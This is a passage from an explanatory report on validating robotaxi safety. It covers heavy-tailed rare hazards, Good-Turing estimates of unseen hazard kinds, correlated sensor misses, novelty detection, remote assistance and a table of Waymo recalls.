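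*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* shows how developers can compare such evidence with a limit. Its safety case combines a measured misperception rate with the assumption that the critical situation arises once every 500 metres. It also conservatively assumes that every hazardous misperception causes a crash. A human expert reviews the margin between the result and the user's chosen threshold. The calculation leaves out two of the ten groups of data because the ODD excludes those conditions. Under UL 4600, the developer would also have to justify that exclusion.

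The robotaxi company can't exclude dark, wet objects in the same way, because it doesn't control what falls off trucks. It could slow the cars in the rain, which gives both channels more time to detect an object and makes a collision less severe. It could also ask road crews to report the time and place of every object they remove, and check whether the cars that had just passed recorded it. A rubber mat that three cars drove over without logging anything would be direct evidence against claim C, from a source independent of the cars' sensors.

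## Whether rare hazards are few enough to find before release

If three robotaxis drive over a rubber mat without recording it, the developers can correct the cars' response to rubber mats. How much safer this makes the cars depends on how many other kinds of object they would miss. Extended testing will find most of them if there are a few hundred, but if there are hundreds of thousands, each extremely rare, developers can correct the response to one kind after another for years and barely reduce the risk.

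In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Philip Koopman warned that a *heavy tail* of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, recording failures and fixing them. Surprises have a heavy tail if there are so many rare kinds that together they account for much of the risk.

### Two worlds with the same rate of surprises

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates the problem with a test of a billion miles, roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world. The cars initially encounter one unsafe surprise per million miles. Koopman compares a world in which these surprises come from 100 kinds of event with one in which they come from 100,000. The table adds the expected number of kinds that appear in each world, assuming that surprises occur independently.

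| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between encounters with any one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that turn up at least once | All 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds that turn up exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Distance between surprises after all fixes | Usually no surprises left | About 1.01 million miles |

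Suppose developers encounter rare hazards about 1,000 times. If there are 100 kinds of hazard, they meet each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they fix about 1,000 of them, which is only 1 percent, so the cars are almost as unsafe as before.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show which distribution of hazards real cars face. Koopman's slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Koopman later wrote in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, but that developers need to catch only enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. Koopman thinks that could easily take another decade, if it is possible at all.

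Developers can also search for surprises instead of waiting to meet them on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, model when searching helps. In their model, a single defect makes a car fail in a share *q* of randomly selected scenarios. If developers run *t* random tests and fix the defect once it appears, the expected failure probability afterwards is *q*(1 − *q*)^*t*. If each test instead uses a selected scenario that reveals the defect with probability *d*, the expected failure probability is *q*(1 − *d*)^*t*. The selected scenarios are therefore better only if *d* is greater than *q*.

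If well-designed tests made every kind in the 100,000-kind world 100 times as frequent as on the road, a billion test miles would reveal 63 percent of the kinds. Fixing those would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles, which is much better than 1.01 million, but 37 percent of the kinds would remain unfound. These figures also depend on the tests including every kind, and *d* is zero for any kind that no designer or scenario generator includes.

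### Counting the kinds that turned up once

Developers can use their own test records to estimate whether rare hazards are few enough to find before release. The idea comes from the study of animal populations. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), Fisher, Corbet and Williams used counts of rarely seen species to learn about species that nobody had seen. The statistician I. J. Good later showed that the number of things seen only once is evidence about the chance that the next observation will be something new.

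The result is the *Good-Turing estimate*, which Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, define as a simple fraction. Applied to surprises, it is:

share of surprises from kinds not yet seen ≈ kinds that turned up exactly once / all surprises so far

This works because, if a kind of surprise appears only once in the record, the rest of the record contains no others like it, so that surprise would have been new if it had come last. The fraction is the share of surprises that would have been new in this way.

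In the 100-kind world, almost no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the 100,000-kind world, the estimate is 990 divided by 1,000, or 99 percent. Multiplying the estimate by the number of surprises per mile gives the rate that would remain after perfect fixes. The total number of surprises cancels out, so this rate is the number of kinds seen once divided by the distance driven. For the 100,000-kind world, that is 990 per billion miles, or one surprise per 1.01 million miles. This matches Koopman's figure, but the developers can calculate it without knowing how many kinds exist.

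Developers could tell these two cases apart after about 30 surprises, or about 30 million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, they have a 99 percent chance of having met some kind twice by then. If there are 100,000 kinds, the chance is about 0.4 percent.

Real roads probably lie in between. If half of the surprises came from 50 kinds and the other half from 50,000, about 495 of the 1,000 surprises would each be the only one of its kind. Fixing every kind found would roughly double the distance between surprises, to 2 million miles. A developer that needs a tenfold improvement would then know that more of the same testing is unlikely to deliver it.

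Developers have to keep counting occurrences of each kind of hazard after fixing it. If they fix each problem immediately and record only failures, every kind in the 100-kind world appears once, so the estimate is 100 percent even though almost nothing remains to be found. They could instead track how quickly new kinds appear. In the last 100 million miles of the test, the 100-kind world would almost certainly produce no new kinds, while the 100,000-kind world would produce about 99.

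### Where the count can go wrong

The estimate depends on somebody noticing the surprises. If developers in the 100,000-kind world notice a random half of them, they record about 500 surprises and 497 kinds seen once. The share is still about 99 percent, but the calculated rate falls to one surprise per 2 million miles, half the true rate. The error can be worse for objects like the plywood wave, which may not be recorded at all.

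The estimate also assumes that surprises arrive independently. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that many do not. Halloween brings out many unusual-looking pedestrians at once, a storm affects every car in an area, and a clock change affects the whole fleet. Suppose two test cars pass each odd object in the 100,000-kind world. Almost every kind in the record then appears at least twice, so the estimate falls from 99 percent to zero. Developers can correct for this by counting each object once, however many cars pass it. It's less clear how to count a costume that appears on 50 streets in one evening.

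The most difficult assumption is that developers can sort surprises into kinds consistently. The estimate will be close to 100 percent if they treat every scratched mattress as a new kind, and close to zero if they put everything under "object in the road".

Suppose the 100,000 kinds of object expose only 100 weaknesses in the detector. Testing could then be nearly complete after covering a small fraction of the objects, provided that a fix prompted by one object also works for the others that expose the same weakness. ISO 21448's practice of tracing hazards back to functional insufficiencies is meant to lead to such general fixes.

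Developers can test this hope without sorting the surprises. They could fix the cars using the first 500, then replay the other 500 through the new software. If it handles 450 of them, the fixes work well beyond the objects that prompted them, and surprises should occur at about 10 percent of the original rate. If it handles only two or three, the situation resembles Koopman's scenario with 100,000 kinds of surprise.

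A fix may not work for the problem that prompted it. Koopman cites a March 2026 press report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that such problems are harder to correct in systems that learn the driving task end to end, but says the cause is still uncertain.

Even a perfect count of hazards covers only the roads the cars drove on during the test. For example, nobody could have used records from before e-scooters became common to predict how often cars would meet them.

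The estimate is also unstable when few surprises have been recorded, so it becomes less reliable as the car gets safer. If there have been ten surprises and only one kind has appeared exactly once, the estimate is 10 percent. If the next surprise is also a new kind, the estimate rises to 18 percent.

Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves an unstable estimate toward 50 percent. In 360 experiments with artificial distributions and collections of text, their corrected estimates were more stable in small samples with many rare kinds. For a safety argument, the correction is cautious if the original estimate is low, but if the estimate is 99 percent, it makes the car look slightly better than the record suggests.

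### Complete catalogues of incomplete lists

No published study appears to have applied the Good-Turing estimate to the surprises an automated car encounters. The closest research on driving examines whether a catalogue of traffic scenarios is complete.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues treat this as a *coupon collector's problem* in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019). The problem is like working out how many football stickers someone must buy to complete an album. They sort recorded driving into types such as lane changes and emergency braking, then add a hypothetical type that nobody has seen. A simulation draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, to estimate how many scenarios developers need. Developers can stop collecting data once they have more scenarios than this estimate and have found no new type.

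The method needs about 3,000 scenarios for a 95 percent chance of seeing every type in an invented highway distribution if the missing type makes up one in 1,000 scenarios. It needs about 30,000 if the type makes up one in 10,000, and about 333,000 if it makes up one in 100,000. These numbers are close to three divided by the missing type's frequency, and the mileage stopping rule works the same way. Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four distributions. The fourth came from US driving data, which earlier researchers had sorted into six types of their own choosing.

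This result covers only one missing type, but a heavy tail contains thousands. Developers can cover them all together, without listing them, by fixing the catalogue before collecting the data and treating anything outside it as a single missing type. If 3,000 new scenarios then contain nothing outside the catalogue, developers can be 95 percent confident that all missing types together make up less than 0.1 percent of scenarios.

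Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the coupon-collector method to highD, a public set of drone recordings from German highways. A neural network sorted 9,841 training scenarios into different numbers of categories. The researchers then calculated how many scenarios they would need for a 95 percent chance of seeing every category, including a new one that made up one in 1,000:

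| Categories in use | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts the 2019 finding that the number of types does not matter. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the rarest known category can determine the result. If a category contains only one of the 9,841 scenarios, its estimated frequency is about one in 10,000, and it takes about 30,000 scenarios to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it again. This would explain the jump at 128 categories. Similarly, Hauer and colleagues' invented city distribution has only 30 types, but some are so rare that the method needs about 46,000 scenarios.

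The highway study uses real data, but it can't measure how often cars meet odd objects. Its scenarios contain only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds, so a plywood wave would not appear in them. The network also assigns every scenario to the closest existing category, even if none fits well. Because the researchers balanced the data to make lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes about equally common, the category frequencies don't match those of ordinary traffic.

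Other studies measure *coverage*, the share of listed scenario classes that appear in the test drives. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), 113,767 segments of simulated driving covered 97 percent of the classes in a coarse classification but 26 percent in the most detailed one, leaving 3,702 classes unseen. In a third classification, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained about three quarters of the segments. This uneven distribution depended on how people had programmed the simulator.

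*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) reports that 100 percent coverage is possible under certain conditions, based on more than 200,000 highD scenarios in ten categories. The paper leaves to future research whether the data and the identified scenarios are complete. Full coverage of a list reveals little about what is missing from it, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that the remaining risk is unknown even after full coverage.

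Work outside driving shows how strongly such results can depend on how situations are sorted. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) used ideas from Good-Turing estimation to assess how well training data cover the situations a machine learning system will meet. The researchers took wearable motion sensor data on 14 activities and divided the activities into 44 and then 78 states, according to the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The share of use in poorly covered states rose each time. With an even finer division, about 95 percent of use fell into states with fewer than five examples. The figure was similar for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

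Pal and colleagues calculated these figures from observed frequencies, which give a state with no examples a probability of zero, so they do not estimate the share of unseen states. The figures show how thinly data can spread across detailed categories, but they provide no evidence that roads have a heavy tail.

### How heavy the tail is

The closest thing to a measured distribution of rare hazards comes from conventional software. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each caused a failure only once per 5,000 years of operation on average.

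This shows that a system can have many very rare faults, but the tail is heavy only if those faults also account for much of the risk. Sixty bugs that each cause a failure about once every 5,000 years together cause one about every 83 years. A single bug that causes a failure every five years produces almost 17 times as many failures as all sixty.

Trends in test driving offer weaker evidence. A study of California's records, included in Zhao and colleagues' survey, found that *disengagements*, in which a human driver takes over or the automated system switches off, were becoming less frequent. That would be surprising if fixes had almost no effect, as in the 100,000-kind world. But disengagements would also fall in a mixed world while developers fixed the common problems, and the trend does not show where the improvement will stop.

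Koopman's heavy tail is therefore plausible but unmeasured. Koopman and Wagner argue that if it exists, finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios for high confidence in the car's safety may be too expensive. This could be true even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough. A company with a large test fleet could help settle the matter by publishing how many surprises its cars have had and how many of those were the only one of their kind.

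### Surprises outside every list

A more fundamental criticism of ISO 21448 is that its search methods could not identify some surprises. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, call the source of such surprises *ontological uncertainty*, which means complete ignorance of something relevant. They imagine people who believe the universe contains only two planets. These people predict the planets' positions more accurately as they make more observations, until a third planet disturbs the orbits and their model fails. Gansch and Adee conclude that developers can never rule out such surprises in an open environment. They also consider ontological uncertainty the main contributor to the long-tail problem in validating automated cars.

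Other writers call these events *black swans*. Kalisvaart (2021), in *Introducing edge cases*, compares approving a car with testing a vaccine for side effects, because test driving will seldom include the rarest events. But a vaccine trial can count serious illness from any cause, just as a mileage test can put an upper limit on the total crash rate without a list of hazards.

ISO 21448 is compatible with this reply, and Gansch and Adee themselves suggest basing the release decision partly on an estimate that ontological uncertainty is low enough.

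The heavy-tail argument does not refute this reply. Both of Koopman's worlds start with one surprise per million miles, and a mileage test would measure that rate equally well in either. The number of different kinds of surprise matters only if the rate is too high. If it has to fall by a factor of ten, for example, the number of kinds determines whether fixing them one by one can achieve this.

Bounding the total rate works when developers can cover the necessary distance in testing and the test resembles later service. A software update or a change in the environment can end that resemblance. In the example of the third planet, careful records of the orbits would show errors before anyone knew their cause if the planet had been there all along, but they couldn't show the effect of a planet that arrived after the records ended.

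A limit on the number of crashes also does not limit how many people each crash injures. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on justifying the safety of advanced AI systems, defines a black swan as a rare but catastrophic failure. It uses cars as an example, because many more cars are in service than are thoroughly stress-tested.

Suppose a flash flood traps a large robotaxi fleet once per 10 billion miles and injures 200 passengers. This averages one added injury per 50 million miles. A 300-million-mile test has a 97 percent chance of missing such a flood, and would then support a limit of one injury-causing event per 100 million miles. That limit would be correct for events, but the flood alone would cause injuries at twice that rate. A test fleet of 100 cars, each carrying only a safety driver, could not injure 200 passengers.

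Developers can shorten the test with conservative Bayesian inference, but the result then depends again on their beliefs about unknown hazards. The 2019 method of Zhao and colleagues requires some prior confidence that the car meets an engineering goal. This confidence can come from simulation or from verification of the car's safety systems. Suppose the goal is one crash per billion miles and the acceptable limit is one per 100 million. To be cautious, the assessors assume that a car that misses the goal is only just worse than the limit, because such a car is hardest to detect by testing.

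Assessors who are 90 percent confident beforehand that the car meets the goal need about 83 million crash-free miles to be 95 percent confident that it meets the limit. If they are only 50 percent confident beforehand, they need about 327 million. Counting the kinds of surprise that recur can help them choose between these starting points. If 990 of 1,000 surprises were each the only one of their kind, assessors have little reason to start at 90 percent, however many problems the developers have fixed.

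## Whether a vehicle can respond safely to an object it cannot identify

A human driver who sees a plywood wave in the lane can brake without knowing what it is. If a car also stops for or avoids anything solid, the wave belongs to a category its developers foresaw, "a solid object in the lane". They don't need a complete list of odd objects, so it matters less how many kinds there are.

Developers have to show that the car detects solid objects of every kind, including kinds missing from their tests. Under ISO 21448, the evidence is how often a broad triggering condition, the presence of any solid object, leads to hazardous behavior. Under UL 4600, the evidence includes the false negative and false positive rates of perception. Both standards require a representative sample of objects instead of a complete list. The claim covers only hazards posed by solid objects, so a car that meets it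 could still drive through emergency tape or into a flooded underpass.

Ed Olson, chief executive of the automated driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision algorithms do a "pretty good job" with odd-looking objects, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. He considers unusual human behavior harder. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark of 52 real driving scenes, has only known classes in its training scenes but adds unknown objects in its test scenes, and these remain a major challenge for current 3D perception systems. Both assessments could be right, because detecting nine odd objects out of ten might count as a pretty good job, while the robotaxi safety case described earlier allows only one miss in a thousand.

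### Two sensors that miss the same object

Annex C of ISO 21448 lets developers use redundancy to reduce testing. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this applies when several channels can each perform a function alone and the car stays safe as long as one of them works. Developers can then set a looser validation target for each channel, but they must analyze whether the channels share weaknesses and include any dependence in their statistical model.

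Betschinske and colleagues add that a fully independent channel for something as complex as emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable. A monitor simpler than the main channel would cost less, but *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that such a monitor can detect only some of that channel's errors.

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, they both miss one object in a million. Now suppose that 1 percent of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss the object. Out of a billion objects, the camera misses a million. The radar misses 10,000 of those for the shared reason and about 990 of the rest by chance. Together, the sensors miss about 11 objects in a million. If the car encounters one object per 100 km, it fails to detect an object about every 9 million km instead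 of every 100 million km.

Improving the sensors also helps less than it would if their misses were independent. Halving both miss rates would cut the rate at which both sensors miss to a quarter if the misses were independent, but only to about half if 1 percent of the camera's misses still shared a cause with the radar's.

If each sensor misses an object with probability *p*, the general formula is:

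P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, which is 0.01 in the example. When misses are rare, *ρ* is roughly the probability that one sensor misses an object that the other has missed.

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) extends this to more sensors with a *beta-binomial model*. One way to understand the model is that each situation has its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and each sensor then misses independently with that probability. Harder situations have higher miss probabilities. *ρ* is zero if all situations are equally hard, but close to 1 if most are easy and a few are nearly impossible, because the sensors then tend to fail together.

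Developers can also use the model to choose how many sensors must report an object before the car brakes. In the table below, each sensor misses one object in 1,000 and reports a nonexistent object once per 10,000 km. Two false reports count as agreeing if they occur in the same kilometre.

| The car brakes if an object is reported by | Misses per million objects, independent | Misses per million objects, *ρ* = 0.01 | False alarms per 100 million km, independent |
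|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 1 | 11 | 20,000 |
| Both of two sensors | 1,999 | 1,989 | 1 |
| At least two of three sensors | 3 | 33 | 3 |

Braking when either sensor reports an object gives the fewest misses but many false alarms. If one false alarm in 10,000 injures somebody in a following car, the 20,000 false alarms would cause two injuries per 100 million km, twice the rate used in earlier examples. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) treats missed objects as the main safety concern, arguing that unnecessary braking does not cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. ISO 21448, by contrast, uses unintended braking as an example of hazardous behavior.

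Requiring two of three sensors to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it can discard a correct detection. If the lidar detects the plywood wave but the camera and radar miss it, the car keeps driving.

### How much independence saves, and what it takes to show it

Berk and colleagues calculate how much redundant sensors could reduce testing. In their case study, three identical sensors take a majority vote, and the system is allowed one dangerous perception error per 10 million hours. Showing that each sensor is reliable enough takes 40 hours of error-free driving if the sensors fail independently, up to 5,900 hours if their failures have a correlation of at most 0.0001, and 19 million hours if they always fail together.

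The paper also warns that if each sensor makes only one error per 10 million hours, a correlation of just 0.00001 raises the system's error rate by a factor of about 7 million. (This figure comes from a different model, because the beta-binomial is numerically impractical for correlations this small.) The resulting rate is still about 30,000 times lower than the target. The danger is that developers assume independence, test for 40 hours, and accept sensors that are much too unreliable.

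Showing that the correlation is low enough can take about as much data as testing the two sensors together, so redundancy may do little to reduce testing. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) derive this in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* To show that the two sensors in the example both miss the same object about once in a million objects, developers must show that *ρ* is no larger than about 0.001. This takes about 2.7 million objects by the paper's approximation, while testing the pair directly takes about 3 million objects without a joint miss.

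Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between neural networks that classified letters or small photographs. Pairs trained on the same data had correlations of 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training on separate data reduced these to about 0.58 and 0.65, but changing the network's architecture made almost no difference. If two detectors that each miss one object in 1,000 had a correlation of 0.58, they would both miss the same 580 or so objects in a million, so the second would catch fewer than half of the first one's misses.

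These were toy problems, and the paper says the results do not directly apply to physically different sensors. Giving networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation further, but not enough for the full reduction in test data.

Developers can instead use the way sensors work to argue that their errors are independent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) says that some pairs of sensors make completely uncorrelated errors. For example, bad weather affects a camera but not a radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse a radar but not a camera. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* adds that the sensor channels must stay separate, because fusing all the sensors into one channel provides overlap but no independence.

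Physical differences between sensors are good evidence that their channels are independent with respect to known causes such as fog, but the channels can still share other sources of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration errors that shift the sensors' measurements relative to each other while every sensor appears to work normally. Software can also freeze or delay data before the measurements are combined. These faults fall under ISO 26262, but they also undermine the claim that the channels are independent.

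Independence between detectors is hardest to show for unforeseen objects. Suppose two detectors each miss one familiar object in 2,000. One object in 1,000 is of an unfamiliar kind, and each detector misses half of those. Within each group, familiar and unfamiliar, the detectors' misses are independent. Each detector then misses about one object in 1,000 overall, but both miss about 250 in a million, because both have trouble with unfamiliar objects. Testing on familiar objects alone would give a joint miss rate of one in 4 million, which is 1,000 times too low.

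A random sample from the road would reveal the problem if somebody labelled the unfamiliar objects. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the labelling by estimating sensor reliability from redundant sensors' reports of whether an object was present, using data from Waymo. Some of the estimates were close, but the results were not robust to the choice of parameters.

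### Detecting that an object is new

A car could also check whether an object resembles its training data and respond cautiously if the object does not. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a component that uses such a check. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians, and it runs only in a simulator. Its ODD is a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

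When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, an *autoencoder* compresses that part of the image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder was trained on the development images, so it should reconstruct similar images well. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SMIRK classifies the object as new and does not brake.

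An independent team tested the component on human figures and simple shapes that the developers had not used:

| Measurement | Requirement | Without the novelty check | With the novelty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The component meets its false positive requirement only with the novelty check, so the safety case depends on the check. It also makes the component miss about 18 times as many pedestrians, though the total stays within the limit.

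The test images showed a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, and almost all of the additional misses involved the construction worker. Over all distances, the check raised the number of missed images from 74 to 87 for the woman, from 4,126 to 4,329 for the child and from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker. The people in the development images wore only casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably treated work clothes as new.

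The published counts imply that SMIRK missed the construction worker in roughly 8 or 9 percent of images within 50 metres, above the 7 percent limit that the developers checked for all pedestrians together and for children separately. SMIRK also keeps ignoring any object it has rejected once, so a single wrong rejection could prevent it from braking. However, it braked and avoided a collision in all four scripted test drives with the construction worker.

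SMIRK assists a human driver, and its novelty check is meant to prevent unnecessary braking, so it is designed to ignore things like the plywood wave. A robotaxi has no human driver and would have to slow down for them. If it mistook a construction worker for something new, it would slow down needlessly, which is much less dangerous than failing to brake.

The robotaxi would also have to check every object its radar or lidar detects, while SMIRK checks only objects that the first network has already classified as pedestrians. Checking the whole camera image did not work for SMIRK, because the background hid the difference between pedestrians and simple shapes. The final version was still so unreliable at close range that the developers switched the check off within 10 metres.

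SMIRK rejected every simple shape, but the independent test included only cubes and pyramids, so it provides very little evidence about unforeseen objects. Thousands of images of these shapes still cover only two kinds of object. Even if those two were a random sample of all kinds of odd objects, the detector could still miss up to 78 percent of kinds, at 95 percent confidence. To show at the same confidence level that it misses fewer than 1 percent, testers would need to try about 300 randomly chosen kinds without a miss.

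Newer detectors work on real lidar data. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its method consistently outperforms earlier ones but produces more apparent false positives. It says these are unlabelled points and are worth flagging because the objects may be missing from the training data. If so, the benchmark overstates the false alarm rate. But a developer still can't use the benchmark to predict how often a car would slow down for something harmless.

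Some situations are new even though every object in them is familiar. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. At the fixed sign, the car should stop and then continue once the way is clear. At the construction site, it should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A novelty check that examines objects one at a time would detect nothing unusual in either scene.

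### Slowing down and stopping

A permanently lower speed helps even if every sensor misses the object. A car with a response time of one second and a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only 15 metres from 30 km/h. If it detects the plywood wave 20 metres away, it can stop in time from 30 km/h, but from 50 km/h it hits the wave at about 41 km/h. If it never detects the wave, a car travelling at 30 km/h hits it with 36 percent of the kinetic energy it would have at 50 km/h. Developers can calculate this benefit without knowing what the object is, though a slower service is less attractive to passengers.

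Restricting the ODD is less dependable when the car has to perceive whether it is inside the permitted conditions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the system misclassifies an unsuitable road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs manual steering. The paper recommends requiring high confidence before the system activates and cross-checking with different kinds of sensors.

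A robotaxi company can avoid part of this problem by setting limits that do not depend on recognizing objects, such as a list of permitted streets. It could exclude fast roads, where hitting an unrecognized object would do more harm. But its cars may still encounter objects they can't identify on the permitted streets.

Stopping also creates a risk, because a stopped car is itself an unexpected obstacle. On a quiet street, other drivers can usually go around it. In a live lane on a fast road, stopping for a flattened cardboard box may be more dangerous than driving over it. A safety case that relies on stopping therefore needs evidence about where the cars stop, how long they stay there and how often other vehicles hit them. Injuries from unnecessary stops also have to count against the same acceptance criterion as injuries from missed objects.

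### Asking a person for help

Robotaxi companies already use remote assistants to help cars in situations that the software can't resolve. Koopman argues that, outside highly constrained operation, robotaxis are not currently viable without them. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives four conditions for this to be safe:

1. The car must detect that it needs help. This is a major technical challenge, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
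2. The assistant must understand the situation, which may require reviewing what happened before the call. For example, the car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
3. The assistant must have enough time and control to resolve the problem. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
4. The assistant's own mistakes must be rare enough, because the car often can't correct them. If an assistant mistakes a red light for green, the car may drive through it.

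The original plywood wave example fails the first condition because nothing prompts the car to call for help. Even if the car did call, help would come too late to prevent the collision, since a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. The car must first detect the wave and stop by itself.

Remote assistance can make it more practical to stop for unidentified objects. If an assistant can quickly confirm that a stopped car is facing a cloud of steam, the car spends less time blocking the lane. Developers could then let the car stop on weaker evidence, so it would miss fewer objects. They would still have to limit false alarms, because remote assistance does not reduce the risk from sudden braking.

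The benefit also depends on how quickly assistants answer. Koopman warns that an event such as a power outage could leave many robotaxis needing help at the same time. If 1,000 cars stop at once and each of 20 assistants spends two minutes per car, it takes 100 minutes to get them all moving again.

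## Whether field feedback finds hazards before they cause harm

Robotaxis will encounter some hazards for the first time in service, no matter how thoroughly their developers search and test beforehand. Both standards expect developers to learn from these encounters.

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers the operation phase. Under it, developers choose topics to observe and follow a process for evaluating and resolving SOTIF issues. ISO lists field monitoring of SOTIF incidents as an example measure for this phase. UL 4600 uses SPIs to tie monitoring more closely to the safety argument than ISO 21448 does.

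A UL 4600 argument also depends more on field feedback than an ISO 21448 argument does, because the developer may still be substantially unsure of the risk at release. Under ISO 21448, the developer has already reached a conclusion about the risk by then and uses monitoring to check that it still holds.

### Encounters before and after a fix

If robotaxis meet a certain hazard once per 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 1 million miles a week will first meet it after about 10 weeks on average. If the developers then need 20 weeks to find the cause, change the software and install it in every car, they should expect two more encounters in the meantime. If the fix prevents all later encounters, the fleet would have about 3 over five years instead of 26.

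The best argument for field feedback is that one car's encounter with a hazard lets the company correct the whole fleet, including cars in cities where the hazard has not yet appeared and cars not yet built.

If the fleet drives *m* miles a week, meets the hazard once per *D* miles and gets a fix after *T* weeks, the expected number of encounters before the fix is:

1 + *mT* / *D*

A fleet ten times as large would first encounter the hazard after one week, but would then encounter it 20 more times during a 20-week delay. To limit those further encounters to two, the developers would have to fix the problem within two weeks. Companies therefore have to fix problems faster as their fleets grow. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and Koopman expects more trouble from edge cases as robotaxi services expand.

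A company can shorten the delay by restricting where its cars drive until the software is ready. If it starts keeping them away from the hazard within a day, the expected number of further encounters falls from 2 to about 0.01. But neither restrictions nor software can prevent the first encounter. If there were 1,000 such hazards, each with a 1 percent chance of injuring somebody per encounter, the first encounters alone would injure about 10 people.

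The argument from feedback therefore holds only if most first encounters are harmless and somebody notices them. The table shows the effect of noticing harmless encounters for a hazard that the fleet meets every 10 weeks and that injures somebody in one encounter out of 100. It assumes the company always hears about injuries.

| Harmless encounters that somebody notices | Average time until the company learns of the hazard | Chance that it learns from an injury |
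|---|---|---|
| All | 10 weeks | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 years | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.7 years | 50% |
| None | 19 years | 100% |

Good monitoring helps much less when a hazard often causes injury. If half of all encounters injure somebody, a company that notices every encounter still has a 50 percent chance of first learning about the hazard from an injury. Developers have to address such hazards before release, either by finding them or by building a car that responds cautiously to whatever it encounters.

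Somebody also has to act on what the monitoring finds. Koopman argues that companies should fix an edge case the first time they see it, without waiting for an embarrassing news story. Because "getting lucky doesn't scale," Koopman considers a potentially severe event a safety problem even if it hurts nobody.

### Five recalls

Waymo's recalls provide a public record of how feedback works in practice. For each recall, the company files a report with NHTSA that includes a chronology. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it carries out a recall by updating their software or limiting where they drive.

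| Problem | First known event | Known events | Fix | Known harm | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | 16 collisions | Software, 7 November to 26 December 2024 | No injuries | Waymo reports a much lower likelihood of collisions |
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | At least 13 before the fix was complete, 12 with citations | Software, 5 to 17 November 2025 | No collisions | Violations continued |
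| Entering a flooded road | 20 April 2026 | 1 | Driving restrictions the same day; final fix still in development on 6 May | None listed; the car was empty | Unclear |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | At least 13 | Software, 16 to 29 June 2026 | None listed | Similar events by the autumn |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | 11 | Software on 6 November 2026, then a halt to freeway driving; final fix pending | No collisions or injuries | Three of the 11 events followed the update |

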